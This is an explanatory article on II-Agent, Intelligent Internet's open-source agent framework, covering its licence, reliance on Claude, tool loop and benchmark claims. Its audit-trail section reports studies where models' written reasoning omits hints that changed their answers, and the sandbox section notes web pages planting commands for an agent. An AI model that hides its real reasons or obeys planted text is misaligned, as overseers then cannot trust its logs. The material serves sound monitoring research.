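# II-Agent, the open-source AI agent framework from Intelligent Internet, and its reception

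## What Intelligent Internet released in May 2025

II-Agent is a general-purpose AI agent framework that the company Intelligent Internet released as open-source software on 20 May 2025. The company offered it as an alternative to commercial agents, above all Manus, a Chinese-founded product that had drawn wide attention two months earlier. Anyone may download, read, change and run II-Agent's code, but the first version could not carry out a task without a connection to Claude, a proprietary language model that the American company Anthropic sells access to.

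An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task is done. For example, if a user asks for a report comparing heat pump prices, the model may need to search the web. A language model by itself can only write text, so it writes a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to run a function, in this case a web search. The software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which may then make further calls to open a page and later save a file. This software is the agent framework, and it supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and user interface. It must also limit what the model reads, because a model can process only a certain amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Many frameworks run the model's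 commands inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that a bad command cannot affect the user's own machine.

II-Agent is a framework and contains no language model. This matters for all the company's claims about it, because a framework can be fully open while the model it uses is closed. The owner of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) private, and users can reach the model only through the owner's paid service.

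Intelligent Internet's founder, Emad Mostaque, is a former hedge fund manager who co-founded Stability AI in late 2020. Stability AI became known for Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator from 2022 that grew out of university research in Munich and Heidelberg. Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board on 23 March 2024, saying he wanted to work on decentralised AI. Several news reports said that unhappy investors had pushed him out. Five days after II-Agent appeared, Mostaque, posting as emadm on the forum Hacker News, described Intelligent Internet's plan as "ai first open source full stack systems for every regulated sector" and named education, health and government among the things that AI should serve openly. The company's index of announcements, *The Blog*, lists II-Agent alongside a dataset for training models to reason, a framework for research agents and a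 family of small medical models. When it announced the research framework, the company said it was founded out of concern about the concentration of power in AI, high barriers to entry, opacity and misalignment, which is the danger that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.

### Manus and the open imitations

Manus opened to invited users on 6 March 2025. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, then had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. A demonstration video in which the agent screened CVs and analysed stocks on its own passed a million views within twenty hours. People began reselling invitation codes, and the Wall Street Journal reported that some sold for more than $1,000.

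Other developers had an obvious motive to copy Manus. Few people had access, and those who did could not see the agent's instructions, run it on their own machines or swap in another model. Copying was also feasible because Butterfly Effect had not trained its own foundation model. Manus relied on American models that anyone with an account could rent, so a rival needed only to write a comparable framework around them. OpenManus, from contributors to the agent project MetaGPT, appeared within days. Suna, from the start-up Kortix, followed in April, and II-Agent in May.

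Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, reportedly for between two and three billion dollars, but China's state planning agency blocked the deal in April 2026. In August Manus said it would return to operating independently. Users stood to lose some data going back to late December, and Manus urged them to make backups, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the original founders are still in charge. Manus 2.0 came out on 29 September with an in-house agent framework, Cascade, and in October Butterfly Effect announced more than $500 million in new funding. The company's reported valuation was $4 billion, about twice the previous figure, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+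 at reported $4B valuation* (2026). Open imitations have not put Manus out of business, but an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026), says it must now compete with improving open-source agent projects, as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic, which build agents into their main products.

### The launch and its claims

Intelligent Internet released II-Agent on 20 May 2025. The developers had opened the project's GitHub repository on 7 April. The release notes there, Intelligent Internet's *Releases*, date version 0.1 to 20 May, and Mostaque linked to the announcement on Hacker News the same day. The date 21 May probably comes from reposts such as Merlin's *II-Agent* (2025), a condensed version of the launch text that appeared in a forum for marketers with that date.

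The boldest launch claim was about performance. In the condensed version, II-Agent "matches or beats closed-source peers" and leads on GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that test an assistant's reasoning, web browsing and tool use. Intelligent Internet's *Augmented Intelligence*, an overview of its research, still advertises the result, a score of 75.57%. In a review the following week, *Open-Source AI Agent II-Takes the Lead in Benchmark Wars*, Li introduced II-Agent as an agent billed as both the smartest in the world and fully open source, then asked how it had scored so high.

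Intelligent Internet was less consistent about the software's maturity. It described version 0.1 as performing at production level but labelled it a pre-release, and when it released V1 much later, it called that the first production-ready version.

In its announcement, Intelligent Internet predicted that everyone would soon have teams of agents helping them in private life and at work, with shared protocols connecting the agents to tools and to one another. It argued that the software at the core should therefore be open, transparent and auditable. Merlin's version lists healthcare, education and finance as fields for later "swarms" of cooperating agents. A hospital, for example, may have to explain afterwards how a system arrived at a recommendation. With an open framework, its staff can read the instructions the model received and check which tools it could call. Version 0.1 also logged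 the model's written "thoughts" as it worked, which the company presented as an aid to debugging and transparency. Manus customers had no comparable way to inspect the framework and had to rely on what the vendor chose to disclose.

An audit of II-Agent's logs and code has limits, however. The logs record the reasoning the model wrote, which may not accurately reflect why it chose an action, and the code does not show how Anthropic trained the model. Those are a large part of what an auditor in a regulated field would want to know.

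### What the Apache 2.0 licence allows

Intelligent Internet published the code under the Apache License 2.0, a widely used open-source licence, and said in *II-Agent V1 is Here* that V1 would stay under it. The licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute the code, and sell products that contain it, without paying or asking permission. Each contributor also grants users a licence to any of the contributor's patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. Users lose this patent licence if they sue, claiming that the software infringes a patent.

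People who pass the code on must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and put a prominent notice in every file they have changed. They must also reproduce the attributions in the project's NOTICE file, if it has one. The licence gives no right to trade under the project's name, and the software comes as is, with no warranty and almost no liability for damage.

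The Apache licence does not require anyone to publish improvements, unlike "copyleft" licences such as the GNU General Public License, which require those who distribute a modified program to release its source code on the same terms. A software firm could therefore adapt II-Agent for clinics and sell the result as a closed product. This makes the code attractive to businesses, but the auditability that Intelligent Internet promised does not automatically extend to products that others build on it.

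### Open code, closed models

The licence covers only the framework's code in the repository, including its prompts, tools and web interface. In an early version of the README (the project's introductory file), preserved in CodexTown's *II Agent*, a copy of the repository under another account, the developers describe II-Agent as an "agentic interface to Anthropic Claude models". To run it, a user needed either an Anthropic API key (a code that ties each request to an account for billing) or a Google Cloud project with access to Claude through the Vertex AI service. The model at launch was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

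II-Agent also relied on outside companies for search. The sample settings in the README include a key for Tavily, a commercial search service for AI programs, with Jina, Firecrawl and SerpAPI as extras. According to Intelligent Internet's feature list for version 0.1, the framework used OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and synthesise speech, and Google's Imagen 3 and Veo 2 to make pictures and video respectively. The software was free to download, but every task incurred charges from at least one other company, and an ambitious task could involve several.

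By 11 June the README, Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent* (2025), offered a choice of models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. It recommended Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 for the best results, GPT-4.1 for speed and low cost, and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a compromise. All of these were closed models. Version 0.2, released the same day, included code by an outside contributor with the username GokuDoku that let II-Agent use models running on the user's own computer through a program called LM Studio. This mattered more for the argument about independence, because a user could now, in principle, run II-Agent on a model whose weights were public. Three weeks earlier, II-Agent had supported only closed models.

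Intelligent Internet had already released models of its own, including a medical model that Mostaque announced two days before II-Agent. The README's list of recommended models for the agent includes none of them. Small specialist models like these serve a different purpose from an agent's model, which has to plan over many steps and make correct tool calls throughout.

Some of the framework's code also came from other projects. According to the June README, Intelligent Internet "incorporated and adapted several key components" from an agent that the company Augment Code had built for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to resolve real problem reports from open-source software projects. Augment Code's agent provided tools for running shell commands, handling files and working through a problem in sequence. For web browsing, the developers extended Index, an open-source browser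 agent. They credited Manus as the inspiration for the architecture of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a framework gives the model before the user's request, but did not explain how they knew Manus's prompts. They invited anyone they had not credited to get in touch.

All this is largely ordinary open-source practice. Developers publish code so that others can build on it, and Intelligent Internet named its sources where users would look for them. Taking a design idea from a competitor is also common. Relying on closed models does not make the framework less open, since much open-source software runs on proprietary hardware or connects to commercial services. Manus also ran on rented models, but its maker, Butterfly Effect, kept its framework private. By publishing a similar framework, Intelligent Internet gave developers something they could not get from Manus.

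The opposing argument, that II-Agent leaves its users dependent on Anthropic, is harder to answer. Much of an agent's ability comes from its model. The open-source agent that the company said had overtaken closed ones was an open framework around a closed model, so Anthropic deserved a share of the credit for its scores. Users are also in a weaker position than the word "open" suggests, because Anthropic can raise its prices, change its terms or withdraw a model, and the Apache licence doesn't protect them from any of this. A clinic that installs II-Agent on its own server and connects it to Claude still sends the text of its requests, including any patient details in them, to an outside company. Mostaque has himself objected to this kind of arrangement. In "Master Plan", a later essay on the company's blog, he warned of a world of opaque, centralised models in which "our agency is rented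 back to us as a subscription service".

Both cases are sound within their limits, because they concern different claims. Intelligent Internet did release an open framework, under a licence that lets others do nearly anything with it, and its borrowings don't make it less open. The claim to have produced an open agent that rivalled the closed ones is weaker. Supporting it would require a comparable result from II-Agent running on a model with public weights, and the launch version worked only with Claude.

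## How the agent works

Version 0.1 of II-Agent, from May 2025, left the reasoning to Claude. The framework decided what Claude read before each step, carried out the action that Claude chose and kept a record of the result. It did this in a fixed cycle. When a user types a request, such as the one for a report on heat pump prices, into a terminal or II-Agent's web page, the framework goes through these steps:

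1. It builds the system prompt, adding details of the current session to its standing instructions.
2. It adds the history, which at first is only the user's request. In later cycles it also includes all the model's replies and tool results so far.
3. It estimates the length of all this in tokens and shortens the history if it is over budget.
4. It sends everything to the model, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one needs.
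5. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a web search for heat pump prices, the framework runs it.
6. It adds the result to the history and starts again.

The framework has to send the history with each call because Claude keeps no memory between them. This makes long tasks expensive. Once the history reaches 100,000 tokens, ten more cycles send Claude at least a million tokens, most of which it has processed before.

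The agent runs only one tool call per cycle. *My Understanding of Agent Architecture*, an essay about a different agent with a similar rule, gives three reasons for it: several results arriving together can overfill the context window, one call often depends on another's result, and errors are harder to trace when calls run in parallel. The rule also means that every action needs its own model call, which adds cost and delay.

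Unless an error breaks it off, a run ends in one of three ways:

- The model replies without calling a tool, and the framework treats the reply as final.
- The model calls a special tool to hand in its answer.
- The run reaches the maximum number of cycles, whether or not the task is done.

The framework does not check the answer, so the model's own assessment is the only test of whether it has succeeded. The limit on cycles only keeps an agent that is making no progress from running up charges indefinitely.

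### The planning tool

II-Agent usually plans before it acts. When Li asked it to recreate Nokia's Snake game for the web, it first wrote a seven-step plan that began with the page's structure and ended with testing and deployment. For longer reasoning, the framework gives the model a planning tool that only records numbered thoughts.

Each call to the tool contains one thought, its number, an estimate of how many thoughts the model will need, and whether another should follow. Playbooks' *Sequential Thinking MCP server*, a directory entry for the published tool behind this design, also lists optional inputs for revising an earlier thought or branching off from it. For example, in thought 1 of 5, the model might propose ranking heat pumps by purchase price. After reading about electricity use, it could mark thought 3 as a revision of thought 1 and rank them by their cost over ten years. It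 could also branch from thought 2 to consider ground-source pumps separately. According to *Sequential Thinking*, a guide to the same tool, a user who inspects the tool log should see repeated calls with these fields, so the user can see afterwards where the model changed its approach.

The idea goes back to a simpler tool that Anthropic introduced on 20 March 2025 in *The "think" tool*. Its only input is the thought itself. Simon Willison's blog post, also titled *The "think" tool* (2025), reproduces the definition that Claude receives. According to that definition, the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database" and only adds the thought to a log.

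II-Agent got its sequential thinking tool from Augment Code, the company whose components it adapted. Augment's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified* (2025) describes its engineers' attempt to work out what an unpublished "planning" tool in Anthropic's own SWE-bench agent was. It was probably the think tool, since Anthropic reports using a similar one in its SWE-bench tests. Augment's engineers substituted sequential thinking and found that it was effective, but that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking mode did not help. They told the model to allow for at least five thoughts and up to 25, and to run commands between thoughts when it needed more information.

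The think tool takes no action, but it can still help because a language model chooses each token based on the text before it. Once Claude has written that two prices are in different currencies, it can use that observation to choose its next action. Claude's built-in extended thinking mode let it reason before it began to respond. Anthropic intended the think tool for later, when new tool results had come in and the model needed to check whether it knew enough to continue.

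Anthropic's own tests suggest that the benefit of the think tool varies a great deal. The company tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. On airline tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose from 37% to 57%, but only when the researchers gave the model examples of how to reason about such requests. Without the examples, the tool did about as well as extended thinking, which was better than the 37% baseline but well short of 57%. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%, and on SWE-bench the average gain was 1.6%.

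Much of the largest improvement therefore came from the prompt. Augment concluded that SWE-bench scores depend largely on the quality of the underlying model, and that better prompts help only up to a point. The planning tool helped modestly and suited the models of early 2025. In a note dated 15 December 2025, Anthropic recommended extended thinking over a separate think tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved.

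### Do the recorded thoughts form an audit trail?

Intelligent Internet lists a "transparent decision-making process" among II-Agent's methods, and Li wrote that the planning features create an audit trail. This is a fair description of the agent's actions, because the framework runs every tool call itself. It can log what the agent searched for, which pages it retrieved and what its commands printed, without relying on the model to report them accurately.

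The thoughts are weaker evidence, since they may omit the real reason for a choice. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, II-Agent's model at launch, acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time.

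Young then tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the problem is widespread but its size depends heavily on the model. The measured rate also depends on how acknowledgement is judged. Young compared three ways of deciding whether a model had acknowledged a hint, and their rates spanned 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases.

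The problem also arises without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents it with ordinary, naturally worded prompts. Some models had systematic biases that their reasoning never mentioned, and some used plainly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still had the problem. By September 2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) described the behavioural evidence of such omissions as extensive. Its experiments insert errors into a model's reasoning to test whether the rest of the text follows them, and it argues that how much written reasoning influences the answer depends on the difficulty of the task.

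None of these percentages carries over directly to II-Agent, whose thoughts are inputs to a tool rather than reasoning before a multiple-choice answer. However, one of Young's results suggests that it matters where a model writes its reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgements in the models' thinking text in about 87.5% of cases, but in their subsequent answers in only about 28.6%. A thought in II-Agent's planning tool is working material, like the thinking text, but the model submits it as part of its visible output, like an answer.

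In the heat pump task, the agent might recommend a pump because a web page called it the experts' choice. The log would contain the page, but the recorded thoughts might include only the price, or be missing altogether, since the model decides when to use the planning tool. To find the real reason, an auditor could rerun the task with that sentence removed from the page and see whether the recommendation changed.

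*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He et al., 2026) describes a way to detect such gaps from inside the model. The method traces how the model's internal computation develops as it writes each token, then uses a trained classifier to find where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. An auditor could not apply this method to II-Agent's launch version, which ran only on Claude, because it requires access to the model's internals.

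The thoughts are still worth keeping. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it does not match the model's computation, as long as it tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety. It also helps with debugging, because a developer who reads "assume all prices are in dollars" has found a mistake, whatever else influenced the model.

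### Tools for files, commands and the web

To change a file, the model supplies the passage to replace and the new text, so it does not have to rewrite the whole file. Augment, whose file tools II-Agent adapted, tried more elaborate editing methods and found them unlikely to improve scores.

The agent runs commands in a shell, the program behind a terminal window. II-Agent keeps the shell open between tool calls, so a change of folder or a running web server carries over to the next command. The shell is probably the agent's most powerful tool, because the agent can use it to install software, run and test programs it has written, and search files for a particular word.

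For web research, II-Agent tries simpler methods first. It runs a search, then uses a tool that extracts the text from a page. This is often enough for an article, but some shops show a price only after the visitor has chosen a size or closed a notice. For pages like these, the agent can operate a real browser through Playwright, an open-source program. The framework takes a screenshot, the model works out from the image where to click or what to type, and the framework carries out the action and takes another screenshot. Every click requires its own cycle, so a page that text extraction handles in one call might take ten in the browser.

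The web page that comes with II-Agent lets the user watch much of this. Li describes tabs for the agent's browser, code and terminal.

Other tools extract text from PDFs, transcribe recordings, and generate speech, images and video, mostly by calling outside services that users pay for separately. The *Core Capabilities* page of the project's documentation labels these tools experimental. It also lists an integration for "deep research", in which an agent reads many sources to produce a report.

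### The 120,000-token budget

Every tool result goes into the history, so a long task can soon overfill the context window. II-Agent therefore has a budget of 120,000 tokens, according to Li. When the estimate in step 3 of the cycle exceeds this budget, the framework can shorten the outputs of old tool calls, which the agent is less likely to need than recent ones. It can also save a long output to a file and leave only a reference to the file in the history.

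Suppose the agent reads five web pages about heat pumps, each 30,000 tokens long. Their 150,000 tokens would exceed the agent's 120,000-token budget even before the framework added the system prompt and the user's request. If the framework instead saves each page to a file and leaves a reference of, say, 50 tokens in its place, the five references take up only 250 tokens. The agent can then reopen one page in full and still have almost 90,000 tokens to spare. To use fewer tokens, it can use the shell to search all five files for the word "price" and read only the matching lines.

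Saving an old output to a file, rather than just shortening it, keeps the full text exactly as the agent first received it. Without the file, the agent would have to fetch the page again to recover the cut text, and by then the page may have changed or the site may not respond. A person checking the final report can also open the file.

But the model can use the saved text only if it reopens the file. A reference gives the text's location but little about its contents, so the model has to judge whether the file is worth reopening. If it never does, later cycles have only what the model wrote about the page at the time. Suppose the third page has a footnote excluding installation from the listed price. If the model made no note of this, it may rank that pump as the cheapest, and the final report will not show that anything is missing, even though the footnote is still in the saved file.

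### Workspaces, sandboxes and permission

When a user opens II-Agent's web page, the browser connects to the framework over a WebSocket, a two-way link that stays open so that progress appears as it happens. Each connection gets its own agent, with its own history and workspace (a folder for the session's files), so two people can use the same installation without their conversations or files getting mixed up.

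A workspace is much weaker protection than a sandbox. It sets where the agent starts and normally saves its work, but shell commands can still reach other parts of the computer. The software that runs a sandbox blocks such access. In one of Li's tests, the agent tried to start a website on port 8000 (a port is a numbered channel for network traffic), but II-Agent's own server was already using that port. A sandbox with its own network would have prevented the conflict.

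Intelligent Internet described the shell tool as running commands "in a secure environment", but its instructions for the first version were for installing the framework directly on a computer and mentioned no container or other barrier. Commands from an agent installed this way run with the same rights as the user who started it. A bad command could delete personal files or read the settings file that holds the user's API keys. The model might write such a command by mistake, or because a web page it has read contains text designed to make it do so. By 11 June, Intelligent Internet recommended installing II-Agent with Docker, which runs programs in containers separated from the rest of the machine. Later versions added sandboxes.

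Users of the command-line program could also start it with an option that makes the agent ask permission before it runs commands. The option is off by default, as it is in Augment's agent, but Augment's README (2025) also describes a way to put the workspace inside a Docker container, which II-Agent's early list of options does not include. Asking permission lets the user stop a dangerous command, provided that they understand it. However, someone has to stay at the keyboard, so the agent can no longer work through a long task alone.

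## What the benchmark scores show

Intelligent Internet's claim that II-Agent beats closed agents rests mainly on its GAIA score. At launch the company reported 75.57% for II-Agent and roughly 65% for Manus. The company ran II-Agent's test itself, on the part of the benchmark whose answers are public.

### How GAIA works

In *GAIA* (2023), Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues presented 466 questions that they and paid annotators had written. Most questions require an assistant to find facts on web pages or in an attached file, such as a spreadsheet, image or recording, and combine them. A few are self-contained puzzles. All the questions are in English, and people find them simple in concept but often tedious.

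The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, which depend roughly on how many steps and tools the annotators needed:

- Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. One asks how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne patients, according to a US government website. The answer is 90.
- Level 2 questions usually take between five and ten steps and several tools. One shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the federal standard.
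- Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. One starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant must identify one of them, find the group that astronaut trained with, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space.

Every question has a single official answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. A program compares the agent's answer with it, ignoring small differences of format. The program gives no partial credit and does not assess the reasoning. This makes scoring quick and objective, but an agent that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets full marks.

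Mialon and colleagues estimated that people answer 92% of the questions correctly. They based this estimate on the annotators who checked the questions, so it applies to careful paid workers rather than the general public. GPT-4 with plugins, one of the strongest assistants of the time, answered 15% correctly.

### Public answers and the validation set

The benchmark's makers withheld the answers to 300 questions, which they use as the test set for a public leaderboard. They published the answers to the rest, the validation set, so that developers could score themselves. Intelligent Internet used the validation set and explained that Manus and OpenAI had done the same. *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test*, from a competitor, also describes the scores of Manus and OpenAI's Deep Research as validation scores. Using the validation set allowed a comparison with Manus, but it also made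 the score easier to inflate, even by accident.

GAIA's makers tried to choose questions whose answers did not appear in plain text on the web. Once the validation answers were public, an agent could search for a question and find a copy of the dataset or an article that discusses the question. Such articles are common. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), for example, prints 27 Level 1 questions, most of them in full, and Intelligent Internet's own launch post gives the official answer to one of them. The underlying model may also have been trained on the answers. Developers who can see which questions their agent gets wrong may adjust its prompts until it gets those questions right, without making it better at new ones.

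Readers could tell from II-Agent's logs if a search had turned up an answer, but a memorised answer would be harder to spot. Intelligent Internet published full logs for what it calls "some samples", so readers can check those questions but not the whole score.

None of this is evidence that II-Agent looked anything up. An agent's scores on the two sets can differ by several points. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports that an earlier agent, Omne, scored 46.06% on the validation set and 40.53% on the test set, a gap that chance or slightly harder test questions could explain. H2O.ai reported 75% for its own agent on the test set, almost the same as II-Agent's score. H2O.ai's result is stronger evidence of ability because its agent could not have found the answers online.

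### A score that does not fit the number of questions

Mialon and colleagues report 166 questions in the public set. Later sources, including *SCOPE* (2025) and *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard page from a Princeton University team, give 165. No whole number of correct answers produces a score of 75.57% with either total. With 165 questions, 124 correct answers give 75.15% and 125 give 75.76%.

One of several possible explanations is that the company left some questions out. With 165 questions or fewer, the only result that rounds to 75.57% is 99 correct answers out of 131. That would mean the company excluded 34 questions, about a fifth of the set. In that case, the score on the full set could be anywhere from 60%, if II-Agent would have failed all 34, to 81%, if it would have passed them all. The lower figure is below the score the company gave for Manus.

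The company may instead have averaged several runs, but it would have needed at least 13 complete runs for the average to round to 75.57%. It could also have averaged the scores for the three levels without allowing for their different sizes, or made a mistake. Neither Intelligent Internet's research overview nor the June 2025 README describes any runs, exclusions or averaging.

An agent's score also depends on the number of attempts. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on another agent's GAIA results, distinguishes Pass@1, the chance of a correct answer in a single run, from Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N runs is correct. If an agent's Pass@1 on a question is 50%, its Pass@3 is 87.5%. Developers can therefore raise a score considerably by counting the best of several attempts, and readers can compare two agents only if both scores count attempts in the same way.

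Even if II-Agent answered every question once, its lead over Manus would be uncertain. A score near 75% on 165 questions has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and Manus's score has a similar margin. If the two results are treated as independent, II-Agent would need a lead of about ten points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### The disputed questions

Intelligent Internet complained that GAIA contained wrong official answers, dead links and unclear wording. The complaint is plausible in general. Mialon and colleagues had two more annotators independently answer every question, and found only 68% of the questions were good as first written. They corrected or removed the others, but acknowledged that some ambiguities probably remained.

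One of the company's examples looks like a real error. The question concerns works from before 2020 listed on researchers' pages in ORCID, a register that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. According to the company, the official solution counted works from before 2022. If any of the researchers published in 2020 or 2021, the totals would differ, and an agent that followed the question would be marked wrong.

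The company also wrongly objected that the answer to a question about the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge should be 17,000 rather than the official 17. Its post quoted only the end of the question, an instruction to round to the nearest 1,000 hours. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* reproduces the full question, which asks "how many thousand hours" Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at record marathon pace. The Moon's closest approach is about 356,400 km, and Kipchoge's pace is about 21 km/h, so the run would take roughly 17,000 hours, or 17 thousand. The company's reading is understandable, however, because the question also includes an instruction not to use comma separators, which an answer of 17 would never need.

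The company's other examples were a question that depends on a website no longer online and one about penguins that can be read in two ways. Mialon and colleagues had warned that GAIA would decay as web pages disappeared, and suggested removing broken questions every year.

Each question is worth 0.6 percentage points, so these four examples could change II-Agent's score by at most 2.4 points. Faulty questions also affect every agent that takes the test, so they cannot explain a ten-point lead over Manus. They would matter more if Intelligent Internet had dropped or re-marked questions for its own agent and compared the result with a Manus score on the original set.

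### How much of the score belongs to the model?

A GAIA score measures a framework and a model together, and a Princeton team's results show how much the combination matters. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes the team's tests of 14 models in two frameworks, the team's own HAL Generalist Agent and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which II-Agent used at launch. Each score comes from a single run on the 165 validation questions.

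| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.36% | 36.97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a larger reasoning budget | 64.24% | 35.76% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.30% | 57.58% |

With the larger reasoning budget, the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 28 points more in one framework than in the other. This shows that a framework can make a large difference, and it supports Intelligent Internet's view that its own work mattered. II-Agent probably ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the GAIA test. If so, it scored 11 points more than the best result for that model in the table. Some or all of that difference could come from the framework, but some could come from a larger budget, extra attempts, missing questions or the other companies' models that II-Agent uses for tasks such as transcription.

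In the last row, however, Claude Opus 4 did far better in Open Deep Research, the framework in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. How much a framework helps therefore depends on the model, and a developer who switches II-Agent to another model cannot assume that it will keep its advantage.

The comparison with Manus does not separate the framework's contribution from the model's, since Manus is also a framework around other companies' models. To separate them, a tester could run II-Agent and a rival framework several times on the same model, with the same questions, time limit and spending limit. Any consistent difference would then come from the frameworks. Repeating the comparison with a second model would show whether that difference depends on the model.

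### Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro

When Intelligent Internet announced V1, it moved from GAIA to two tests of technical work and reported 61.8% on Terminal-Bench and 45.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. It called the results state of the art.

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks through a computer's command line. One task is to train a small program to classify Yelp reviews, keeping the file under 150 MB and reaching a set accuracy on reviews it has not seen. Automated tests then check the result. In *Terminal-Bench*, Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026) evaluated models and agents on the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and the best scored below 65%.

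Intelligent Internet gives its headline figure of 61.8% without a version number, but the same announcement later refers to "Terminal Bench 2". The figure also fits that version, since 55 of its 89 tasks is 61.8%, while no single run on the original version's 80 tasks would give that result. Which model the company tested is harder to establish. *II-Agent Chat*, an Intelligent Internet announcement that also claims the top result on Terminal-Bench 2, lists Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as available to users but doesn't identify the one tested.

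The announcement of V1 gives no test date either, but version 2.0 of the benchmark only came out on 7 November 2025. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench* (2026), a partial copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, has four entries from December 2025 that scored above II-Agent's 61.8%. If II-Agent ever held the record, it probably did so for a few weeks at most. It compares better with other open-source agents. The best one in Codesota's copy, OpenHands running Claude Opus 4.5, scored 51.9%, about ten points lower, although the two may have used different models.

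Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and agent, because the agent can change the result. Even the same combination can score very differently with different testers. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 76.40% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own framework, and only 57.30% in OpenAI's Codex. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard for the same version, the model scores higher in Codex (83.4%) than in Terminus 2 (78.2%).

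SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to existing software. Its solutions average 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. II-Agent's 45.1% would correspond to 330 of them. Intelligent Internet's announcement does not give the model or date for this result, and a later copy of the company's README shows the result only as an image.

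For this benchmark, there is a comparison of several frameworks on one model. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, reports these results for Claude Opus 4.5:

- Auggie: 51.80%
- Cursor: 50.21%
- Claude Code: 49.75%
- SWE-Agent: 45.89%

Joobandi was writing for Augment Code, which makes Auggie, and took the SWE-Agent figure from Scale AI's leaderboard. The spread of about six points is much smaller than on GAIA. II-Agent's score is slightly below all four, but without knowing its model, a reader cannot tell whether the framework or the model lowered the score. If II-Agent ran on a weaker model than Claude Opus 4.5, 45.1% could be a good result for the framework.

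### Comparison with scores from 2026

The table below compares II-Agent's results with high scores from 2026. The GAIA figures come from *Provider*, the Princeton team's page on Google's models, and from Steel.dev's list of leaderboard results. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* covers two versions of that benchmark. Morph (2026) copied Scale AI's public SWE-Bench Pro scores on 14 September.

| Benchmark | II-Agent | High score in 2026 | Source of the 2026 score |
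|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, validation set | 75.57% | 79.2% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | *Provider* |
| GAIA, official leaderboard | – | 92.36% | Steel.dev |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.8% | 84.7% (GPT-5.5 in NexAU-AHE) | Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | – | 87.64% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Vals AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Snorkel AI |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 45.1% | 61.5% (Muse Spark 1.1) | Morph |

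Of II-Agent's benchmark scores, its GAIA score remains the most competitive. It is still within four points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score, although the leading agents on the official leaderboard have reached the 92% that Mialon and colleagues estimated for people. One of the leaders, Lenovo's Lemon Agent, scored 91.36%. Like II-Agent, it is open source, but it uses closed models from OpenAI and Google.

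II-Agent scored 61.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, well above the median of 44% for the 142 published entries and about 23 points below the best. Scores from later versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 87.64% on version 2.1 but only 64.8% on the harder version 4.0. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored 61.8%, but on version 4.0, which is much harder than version 2.0.

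Most of the gap between II-Agent's scores and the latest ones may come from better models. Vals AI's results for version 2.1 show roughly how large this effect can be, because most of them use the same framework, Terminus 2. In that framework, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.30%, 30 points below Claude Opus 5.5. II-Agent could therefore score much higher on these tests with a newer model, even without improvements to its framework.

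## Later versions, developer uptake and outside tests

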